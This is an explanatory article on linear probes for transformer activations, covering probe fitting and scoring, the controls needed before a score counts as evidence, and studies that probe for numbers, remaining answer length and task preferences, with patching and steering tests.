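# What linear probes reveal about numbers and algorithmic variables in transformer activations

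## What is a linear probe, and what does its score measure?

A linear probe is a regression that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to predict a quantity they already know, such as the size of a number in the input, a running count or an intermediate result of a calculation. Fitting the probe does not change the network. If the regression still predicts the quantity on inputs not used in the fit, the quantity is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations can recover it. Researchers use probes because the text a language model prints is weak evidence of what its activations contain. For example, a model can print a wrong total even though a probe recovers the right one from its activations.

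### Tokens, layers and activations

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits, and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and the feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

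An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that the network computes for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. This vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 640 residual-stream activations, any of which might encode the quantity of interest. Position matters because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens. In "the mug costs 8", for example, the activation at "mug" cannot depend on the 8.

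There is no reason to expect a price to be stored in a single coordinate, such as coordinate 17. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A quantity can therefore lie along any direction and be spread over all the coordinates, so a probe takes a weighted sum of all of them.

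### Fitting the probe

For an activation *h*, the probe's prediction is

prediction = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w* holds one weight for each coordinate of *h*, the dot stands for multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up, and *b* is a constant. The quantity to predict is the target, *y*. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the network on many prompts whose targets are known, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and chooses the *w* and *b* that minimize the sum of (*w*·*h* + *b* − *y*)² over all the prompts. That is ordinary least squares. Ridge regression minimizes the same sum plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, set out both versions and note that the best constant is always the average target minus *w* times the average activation.

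The penalty reduces overfitting. Llama-2-7B, one of the models that Emneby and colleagues probe, has 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream. With fewer prompts than coordinates, least squares can generally fit any set of training targets perfectly, even random numbers. Ridge regression fits the training prompts less closely but keeps the weights smaller, which usually improves predictions on new prompts. The penalty also changes the direction of *w*, which matters when asking whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

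This toy example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose a network's activations have only two coordinates, and every prompt has the form "A pen costs 2 dollars and a mug costs 4 dollars." The probe's input is the activation at the final token, and its target is the price of the mug.

| Pen | Mug (target) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | (6, −2) |
| 2 | 8 | (10, −6) |
| 6 | 4 | (10, 2) |
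| 6 | 8 | (14, −2) |

Neither coordinate gives the mug's price by itself. The first is 10 in one prompt where the mug costs 8 and in another where it costs 4, and the second is −2 in two prompts with different mug prices. The averages are 10 and −2 for the coordinates and 6 for the target. Subtracting them leaves −4, 0, 0, 4 for the first coordinate, 0, −4, 4, 0 for the second, and −2, 2, −2, 2 for the target. The two coordinates are uncorrelated across these prompts, so each weight can be calculated separately, by summing the products of the coordinate and the target and dividing by the sum of the coordinate's squares. The first weight is 16/32 = 0.5 and the second is −16/32 = −0.5. The constant is 6 − (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 0. For the second prompt the probe gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is correct, and it is also exact for the other three. These weights work because the toy network's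 first coordinate is the sum of the two prices and its second is the other price minus the mug's, so half the first minus half the second is the mug's price.

Ridge regression adds λ to the denominator. If λ = 8, the weights shrink to 16/40 = 0.4 and −0.4, the constant rises to 1.2, and the penalty pulls the predictions toward the average of 6, from 4 and 8 to 4.4 and 7.6.

Success on the training prompts proves little, so researchers score the probe on held-out data. In a regression tutorial from Inria, the French national computing institute, a linear model has a mean squared error of 997 on its training data and 2,065 on its test data. Researchers also usually fit one probe per layer and report the best, which can inflate the score. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) ask language models which of two numbers is larger, one in ordinary notation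 and one in scientific notation. They fit a ridge probe with λ = 1 at each layer, on the last token of each number. To avoid inflating the score, they use 8,000 of their 11,200 problems to fit the probes, 1,600 to pick the best layer and the remaining 1,600 to score it.

### What the scores measure

Here is the least-squares probe from the toy case on four held-out prompts, whose activations now carry a little noise.

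| Pen | Mug | Activation | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | (8.4, −2.2) | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 7 | (11.8, −1.4) | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 9 | (10.2, −8.2) | 9.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | (7.0, 1.2) | 2.9 | −0.1 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, here 0.30/4 = 0.075. Its square root, 0.27 dollars, is the typical error in the target's own units. A mean squared error is hard to judge without knowing how much the target varies, so R² compares the two. It is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the targets from their mean. The mug prices 5, 7, 9 and 3 deviate from their mean of 6 by −1, 1, 3 and −3. The squares of these deviations sum to 20, so R² = 1 − 0.30/20 = 0.985. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a widely used Python function for computing R², the best possible score is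 1, always predicting the mean gives 0, and the score can be negative because predictions can be arbitrarily bad.

Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and targets rise and fall together along a straight line. In the toy case it is 0.993. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) fits a separate probe for each layer and position of small transformers and scores each one by correlation. For least squares with a constant, R² equals the square of the correlation on the training data. On new data, R² and the squared correlation can differ, because shifting the predictions by a constant or stretching their scale doesn't change the correlation. Adding 3 dollars to each prediction in the table leaves the correlation at 0.993 but lowers R² to about −0.8.

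Relative error, the error divided by the true value, suits targets that range over many orders of magnitude. Its median in the table is about 4.5 percent. Yuchi and colleagues fit their probes to the base-2 logarithm of each number, take the median absolute error *m* on that scale, and convert it to a relative error of 2^*m* − 1. They also report how often the prediction is within 1 percent of the true number. A stricter test for integers is exact match after rounding, which measures how often the nearest whole number to the prediction is the correct one, as it is for all four toy predictions.

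### Why a high R² can hide poor precision

The toy probe rounds correctly with an R² of 0.985, but on a wider range of numbers the same R² would be useless for that purpose. Rearranging the definition gives

typical error = standard deviation of the target × √(1 − R²)

where the typical error is again the root of the mean squared error. Integers spread evenly from 1 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 28.9. An R² of 0.99 sounds nearly perfect, and it leaves a typical error of 28.9 × 0.1, or about 2.9. Rounding succeeds only when the error is below 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the share of exact matches works out as follows.

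| R² | Typical error, integers 1–100 | Exact after rounding | Typical error, integers 1–10 | Exact after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 4% | 0.91 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 14% | 0.29 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 42% | 0.09 | nearly 100% |
| 0.9999 | 0.29 | 92% | 0.03 | nearly 100% |

Rounding a probe's output reliably recovers integers from 1 to 100 only when R² is roughly 0.9999 or higher, and getting 99 percent of them right requires about 0.99995. For integers up to 10, an R² of 0.99 gives the same accuracy as 0.9999 does for integers up to 100.

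The results of Yuchi and colleagues show the same thing in a real model. On Mistral-7B, their best probe reaches an R² above 0.998 on the mixed-notation numbers, with a median relative error of about 2.3 percent. For a number near 570, that is an error of 13, enough to confuse 570 with 580. Across the models they tested, ranking two numbers by the probe's predictions did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15 percent of each other. R² can be this high despite such errors partly because the probe predicts the logarithm of each number. Their numbers have between two and nine digits, so the logarithms span almost 27 units. If the logarithms were spread evenly over that span, a typical error of a quarter of a unit, or 19 percent of the number itself, would still leave R² near 0.999.

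R² compares the error with the spread of the target, so it also changes with the choice of examples. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports ridge probes for counts in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. At the best layer, R² is 0.997 on all examples and 0.949 on the easy ones alone. Errors of the same size would produce both values if the counts in the easy examples had about a quarter of the spread, so the lower R² does not show that the probe is less precise on them. Reports of R² should therefore include the range of the target, and preferably the error in the target's own units.

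### Why researchers keep the probe linear

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, would often score higher, but it could do the calculation itself. In the toy case, the activation holds the sum and the difference of two prices. Subtracting the square of the difference from the square of the sum and dividing by four gives the product of the prices, so a probe that could square its inputs would recover the product perfectly from a network that never multiplied anything. A linear probe can't do this exactly, but it can come close. Fitted to the products in the four training prompts, it reaches an R² of 0.93 on them, since a product rises with both of its factors. Control tests are needed because a linear probe can score this high on a quantity the network never computed.

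In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) use information theory to argue for simple probes. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can't hold more information about the input than that layer did. But later layers can put the information in a more usable form. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but a person who needs to escape the lion can use only the photograph.

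In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) describes the opposite view. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the most complex probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold about a property. Their argument is sound, but that estimate is rarely interesting for numbers. When a prompt contains a price, the early layers hold everything needed to work out the price or any sum that involves it, so a powerful enough probe would succeed almost anywhere in the network. A linear probe instead measures how much of that work the network has already done by a given layer.

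The architecture gives another reason, since every layer, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map, which computes weighted sums of the coordinates. If some *w* recovers the mug's price, the next layer could too, by using *w* as a row in one of its matrices. Layer normalization recenters and rescales the vector before each layer takes it in, but Elhage and colleagues note that this step can be folded into the linear map, apart from a scaling factor that varies between vectors. The argument shows only that the next layer could extract the price. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) likewise takes a probe's success to mean that a simple readout can access the information.

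### From thermometers to a critical review

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. A year later, Alain and Bengio introduced the same idea for image networks and gave the probe its name. They fitted a linear classifier at each layer to predict the image's class, and kept the classifier's training from changing the network. They compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once without disturbing what they measure. Although the image classifier ResNet-50 was not trained to make its intermediate layers linearly readable, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block they measured.

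Over the next few years researchers applied probes to translation systems, sentence embeddings and then transformers, mostly to look for grammar. Eric Wallace and colleagues looked for numbers in embeddings in 2019. In a review of this work posted in 2021 and published in 2022, Belinkov found that its conclusions were often less rigorous than its methods. Researchers took a good score as evidence that a representation was of high quality, or that information was readable or usable, frequently without defining these words. In Belinkov's formal account, the score depends on four things: the model, its training data, the probe and the probe's training data. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a baseline.

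Belinkov's other main objection is that a probe's success doesn't show that the property it predicts affects the model's output, because researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for a concept. Testing such a hypothesis requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

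### Patching, ablation and steering

A stored quantity counts as used, not just decodable, when changing it inside the network changes the output in the way the task requires. Ferrando and colleagues describe the three main ways researchers make such changes.

Activation patching replaces part of the activations in one run of a model with the corresponding part from another run. For example, if a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy", patching in activations from a run on "Paris is in" can change the answer to "France". The patch can replace a whole activation or only its component along one direction, such as the direction of a probe's weights.

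In an ablation, the experimenter removes or blocks a component or direction to see whether performance falls. They may set it to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or swap in its value from an unrelated prompt. Zeroing can produce activations that never occur in the network's normal operation, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret.

Steering adds a vector to the activations to push a stored quantity up or down. In the toy network, adding (1, −1) to the activation raises the probe's reading by one dollar, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The steered model is then asked for the price of a four-dollar mug. If it answers 5, it uses what the probe reads. If it still answers 4, the price is decodable along that direction, but the model's answer depends on something else.

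## What must be ruled out before a probe score counts as evidence?

A probe can predict a quantity accurately from a network that never computed it. This can happen in six common ways, and each has its own control.

| Why the score might be high | Control |
|---|---|
| The regression fitted noise in its training examples | Score the probe on held-out data |
| The result is luck, helped by a search over many layers | Refit the probe on shuffled targets |
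| The probe learned the task itself | Fit the same probe to a task with random answers |
| The probe memorized the values it saw | Hold out whole values or lengths |
| The raw input predicts the target | Regress the target on the input |
| The structure was there before training | Probe an untrained copy of the network |

### Overfitting and chance

Suppose the target is pure noise, and a researcher fits ordinary least squares to 8,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. Once their mean is subtracted, the 8,000 targets form a vector that can vary in 7,999 independent directions. The regression can reproduce whatever part of that vector lies in 4,096 of those directions. Noise spreads evenly over all of them, so the expected score on the training data is

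R² = 4,096 / 7,999 ≈ 0.51

The probe seems to explain half the variance in its training targets, even though they are noise. Testing it on held-out data reveals the problem. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the expected squared error on that data is about twice the variance of the noise, which puts R² near −1. Training on more data also helps, and with 80,000 examples the training R² on noise falls to 0.05.

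Real studies often have fewer examples than this. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe trained on only 2,625 examples, with activations of 5,376 coordinates. A shortage of data can also hide a signal. On one of the study's controls, the score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852. The study also tests on families of examples that were absent from training, since near-copies in both the training and test sets would let an overfitted probe score well.

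Searching many layers and positions makes it more likely that some probe will score well by chance. Across 640 activations, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would flag about 32 on noise alone. Shuffling the targets shows what scores chance can produce. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies this control to ridge probes on models that read the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits visible symbols. The probe's targets are the probabilities of each unseen state given the symbols so far. The control shuffles these targets across the training examples, refits the probe with the same settings and scores it on unshuffled test data. If researchers chose the best layer for the original result, they must also choose the best layer for the shuffled one.

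Scoring better than a probe trained on shuffled targets is weak evidence, because any real relation between input and target is enough to produce that result, including one the model did not create.

### Control tasks and memorized values

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reads a property from the activations or learns to compute it. They probed ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model, for parts of speech. Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

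| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones, so its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorization. The linear probe still gets 71 percent of the random tags right, so keeping a probe linear reduces the risk of memorization but doesn't remove it.

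Memorization is even easier with numbers. The embeddings of one hundred number tokens will normally be linearly independent in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can map them exactly to any hundred targets, even random ones. If the training and test prompts contain the same hundred numbers, a perfect score shows only that the probe can tell the tokens apart. A better test holds out whole values, for example by excluding every prompt containing 37 from the training set. Memorizing the other numbers doesn't help the probe place 37, but if it has found a direction along which size increases, it should still place 37 between 36 and 38. Holding out every number above 80 is a stricter test because the probe then has to extrapolate.

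Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. The best strategy on a control task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They also prove that if different sentences give different activations, the activations for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about the language, not the network. They concede that a network may make information easier to extract, but say that nobody had defined ease of extraction rigorously. This is a good argument against reading selectivity as a measure of information, but a control task can still be used to find out how much of a score the same probe could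 have reached by memorizing.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe. Random labels need a long description even when a large probe can fit them, so the method doesn't depend on tuning the probe's size.

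Control tasks now target the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A running count also tends to rise with position, so probes for it need the same kind of control.

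### Targets that the input already predicts

Many arithmetic quantities, like the product of the pen and mug prices, are close to a weighted sum of the numbers in the prompt. Take two independent numbers, each spread evenly from 1 to 100, with mean μ = 50.5 and variance σ² = 833.25. The best linear prediction of their product from the numbers themselves has

R² = 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²) = 0.86

A linear probe for a value computed from two numbers could score high on a network that only stored those numbers. The control is to regress the value on the two raw numbers and report how far the probe's score exceeds the regression's.

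Choosing which inputs to include takes some judgment. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, an early transformer from Google, with fastText embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always under 9 percent. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a high score required little processing by BERT's layers. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's activations gave more information in all eleven languages, but by at most about 12 percent.

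### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis they used tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports the same kind of false positive in a BERT whose weights were all random. A simple probe did better than chance at classifying 300 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

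A random network still passes on its input. "Awful" and "superb" give different vectors whatever the weights are, and a probe can learn which vectors go with which kind of review. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with many randomized copies. With *B* copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty randomized copies of the model are enough to reach p = 0.048, and the experiments use 100. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

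Their third experiment repeats a well-known result, that a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The randomized copies kept the trained embeddings but had scrambled layers above them, and their R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the scrambled ones, by about 25 standard deviations near the end of the network. So the trained layers add geographic structure, but much of what the probe recovers was already in the embeddings. Randomizing the embeddings as well would instead have tested whether training mattered at all.

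Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy can also understate what training contributed. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network, and a probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy, against 96.6 percent for a probe on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing words.

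Méloux and colleagues argue that such tests address only part of the problem. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, and better error bars won't show which is correct. They also warn against citing a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it. They list random rotation of the activations as a control, but it can't test the probes discussed here, because rotation doesn't change the predictions of least squares or ridge regression.

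### How many tokens are left in an answer

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these controls to a numeric target, testing whether activations partway through a model's answer predict how many tokens remain. It covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets and excludes answers that reached the 1,024-token limit. The probe takes the activations of all layers at once, about 135,000 numbers per token for Llama-3.1-8B, and with so many inputs it must be tested on held-out data.

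The score is the mean absolute error in tokens. The simplest baseline always predicts the median, the best constant guess under this measure. The second baseline uses another probe to predict the total length from the last token of the prompt, then counts down by one per token. A probe that beats the countdown has found information in the middle of the answer that the first estimate lacked. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on five of the datasets:

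| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition math) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Counting down from *n* to 0 | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The probe beat the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two and did worse in five. On MMLU-Pro, the probe's error of 123.6 tokens is well below the constant's 172.5, but the prompt alone would have given the same accuracy.

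Other controls on Llama and GSM8K test how much of the probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt can be explained by surface features. At that point, the constant prediction is off by 58.7 tokens and the probe by 42.3. A ridge regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary is off by 50.5, so surface features account for half of the probe's improvement over the constant. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the model samples its answers at random. Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and found that a typical answer's length differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine. If that difference is taken as the minimum error, the probe removes 69 percent of the constant's avoidable error and the surface regression removes 34 percent.

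When predicting at every token, the real probe had an error of 34.5. Probes fitted to shuffled targets in the same run had errors of 66.5 and 67.6, close to the 70.2 from always predicting a constant. The study didn't test a probe on an untrained copy of the model or a regression on the text written so far. A probe on the embeddings of Qwen3-4B did much worse than one on all its layers, so the current token alone doesn't explain the full probe's accuracy, but the earlier words of the answer might explain a good deal of it.

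When a model counts down to 0, the number it has just written determines how many tokens are left, so a probe can succeed by reading that number. This probably explains why the probe's error rose from 4.1 tokens to 183.8 when Merzouk and colleagues applied it to answers that count upward, where the written number rises as fewer tokens remain. Predicting a constant gave a much lower error of 117.8. The training and test sets also contain the same 301 values of *n*, from 0 to 300, so the low error on the original task doesn't show that the probe works on unseen lengths. Probes fitted to ordinary text transferred better. Pooled over the three models, they beat the constant on 29 of 44 other datasets, compared with 2 of 28 for probes fitted to counting.

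The probe's estimate of the remaining length can also rise during an answer. In Qwen3-4B it rose by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", where the model begins to correct itself, and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions. The probe may have detected that more work was coming, or it may just give a large weight to "Wait", which tends to appear when much of the answer remains. Steering gives some evidence that the probe's direction affects answer length. Adding it at layer 24 of Llama, with strengths from −8 to +8, produced answers 0.65 to 1.21 times the normal length. But Merzouk and colleagues didn't compare it with a random direction, and they note that steering doesn't show that the model uses the estimate in normal operation.

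### Does a probe read value or topic?

The target in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) is less tangible. The study offers Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, two tasks at a time and records which one it completes. From these choices it calculates a value μ for each of 10,000 tasks, such that

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal values give a 50 percent chance, and a difference of 1 gives 84 percent. A ridge probe then predicts μ from the activation at the end of a single task's prompt, with no second task in view. On new tasks, with values from a separate round of choices, the correlation is 0.86, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.74.

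The probe might be detecting only a task's topic. Gemma favors math tasks and avoids harmful requests, so a probe that only recognized math would do fairly well. To test this, the study fits the probe on 11 of 12 topics and tests it on the twelfth. The correlation falls only to 0.82. The same procedure gives 0.63 with activations from the base model, before its training as an assistant, and 0.35 with vectors from a small text-embedding model, which represent only the content of the task's text.

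A raw-input baseline can be too low if the model that encodes the input is weak. The gap between 0.35 and 0.82 looked like strong evidence that the probe detects more than content, but a commenter objected that the embedding model had only 22 million parameters. When the author replaced it with one that had 8 billion, the baseline rose almost to the level of the base model, which removed more than half of the gap.

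*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, used the stronger embedding from the start. With a pool of 6,000 tasks, its probe reached 0.83 on held-out topics in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe beat the embedding in both models, by more on held-out topics than on familiar ones.

Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed is a better test because the topic stays constant. In the first study, prompts such as "You hate cheese" shifted the model's choices and the probe's scores together, with a correlation of 0.95 on the tasks they targeted. Gilg and colleagues compared harmful tasks with benign ones on the same topic. When Gemma acted as its usual assistant, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the benign ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe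 scored them 1.15 higher. A probe on text embeddings of the same conversations scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases, by 3.23 for the usual assistant and 1.01 for the evil character.

That is good evidence against topic as the whole explanation, but not proof, because the prompt that changes the preference also changes the text, and a better text encoder might detect the reversal. The embedding probe did reverse in another test, where the model was prompted to lie.

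Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting raised the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1 percent to 99 percent, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The same approach produced no comparable change in Qwen, even though the probe predicted preferences more accurately in that model.

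## How accurately can the size of a number be read from a language model?

A number in the prompt is a convenient target for a probe because researchers know its value exactly and can generate as many examples as they like. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) ran an early test on three models released in 2023: LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They wrote 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", using two numbers of the same length in each question and writing 1,000 questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits. At every layer, they trained a ridge regression probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the activation at its last digit. They used the logarithm because the numbers range from 10 to almost ten billion.

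The linear probe's predictions on held-out questions had very high correlation and R² at every layer, including the first. But fewer than half of the predictions at each layer were within 1 percent of the true number. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not clearly improve the predictions.

### How R² can be near 1 when most predictions miss

The two results are compatible because the numbers cover a wide range. Suppose each length is equally common and the numbers of a given length are spread evenly. Each extra digit adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 to the logarithm, so the nine lengths contribute a variance of 73.6. Differences between numbers of the same length add only 0.7, for a total variance of 74.3 and a standard deviation of 8.62.

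A probe that detected only a number's digit count would therefore reach an R² of 73.6/74.3, or 0.99, despite making the same prediction for 1,000 and 9,999. An R² of 0.999 leaves a typical error of 8.62 × √0.001 ≈ 0.27 on the logarithmic scale, or about 21 percent of the number, since 2^0.27 ≈ 1.21. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for short and long numbers, the share of predictions within 1 percent can be calculated as follows.

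| R² | Typical error | Within 1% of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 21% | 4% |
| 0.9999 | 6% | 13% |
| 0.99999 | 2% | 40% |

R² would have to be about 0.999994 for half of the predictions to fall within 1 percent. The share within 1 percent is the more informative score here, although repeated numbers may inflate it. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, and about 800 training questions contain them, so almost every two-digit test value also appeared in training.

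Zhu and colleagues checked that their probes recover more than a number's length. As a control, they trained probes to predict a random number that never appeared in the question but had as many digits as the two that did. A probe can predict such a number only through its length. Probes for the numbers in the question consistently did better than these control probes.

In the early layers, the probe's predictions depend mainly on how many digits a number has. At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe makes nearly the same prediction for all numbers of the same length, so a plot of predicted against true values shows horizontal bands. By layer 10 the predictions are close to the true values, and by layer 30 they are noisier again. LLaMA-2-7B gives each digit its own token, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from its token count and then refines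 the estimate.

Precision also falls as a number gets longer. At each digit of eight-digit numbers, Zhu and colleagues probed for the value of the digits so far, such as 12 at the second digit of 12345678 and 123 at the third. The share of predictions within 1 percent of the correct value dropped significantly as the digits accumulated, while R² stayed about the same.

The late fading may also occur in a newer model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reports that the last number in a sequence becomes gradually harder to decode from one layer to the next. But its probes use ordinary least squares with only 4,500 training examples of 4,096 coordinates each, so overfitting could make a slight loss of information in the later layers look like a large one.

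Some of the imprecision may come from the linear probe rather than the model. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used a probe built from periodic waves to recover whole numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from the embeddings of most of the newer models they tested.

### Which stored values affect the answer

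Once a number has appeared, a probe can recover it at every later token of the question, though less precisely at the last one. Zhu and colleagues used activation patching to find out which of these copies affect the model's answer. They tested Mistral-7B on four-digit sums, most of which it gets right. They ran each question again with the first number changed to 9999, then copied activations from that run into the original run, one layer and position at a time.

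Before layer 14, patching the digits strongly changed the answer, while patching the last token of the prompt had little effect. After layer 20, the reverse was true. Patching the other words had almost no effect at any layer, even where a probe could recover the number from them.

For 5678 + 1234, replacing the layer 8 activation at the last digit of 5678 with the one from the end of 9999 changed the answer from 6912 to 6913, as if only the final 8 had become a 9. A probe recovers the value 9999 from the inserted activation, but if the model had added that value, it would have answered 11233. Patching the 5 gave 10912, which is 9678 + 1234, and the other two digits followed the same pattern. In these sums, the model therefore appears to use each digit separately rather than the size of the whole number, which the probe recovers at the last digit.

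Steering experiments support the probe more strongly. Zhu and colleagues fitted a probe for the model's own answer at the last token, then added the probe's direction to six consecutive layers while the model wrote. At layers 14 to 19, this raised the answer in 73 percent of 1,000 questions, far more often than adding the normalized activation did. Reversing the direction lowered the answer, with a similar pattern across layers, which is hard to explain if the vector only damages the calculation.

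But any larger number counted as a success. In one example, steering changed the answer to 2936 + 3519 from 6455 to 12515. Zhu and colleagues also added a vector calculated to raise the probe's reading by a chosen amount, but the model kept giving its original answer. The direction can push the answer up or down, but this experiment gives no evidence that it can set a particular value.

### Scientific notation and scientific papers

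In 2026, Yuchi and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harder questions that mix notations, such as whether 580 or 5.7 × 10² is larger. A single probe fitted to both notations had a median error of 2.3 percent on Mistral-7B.

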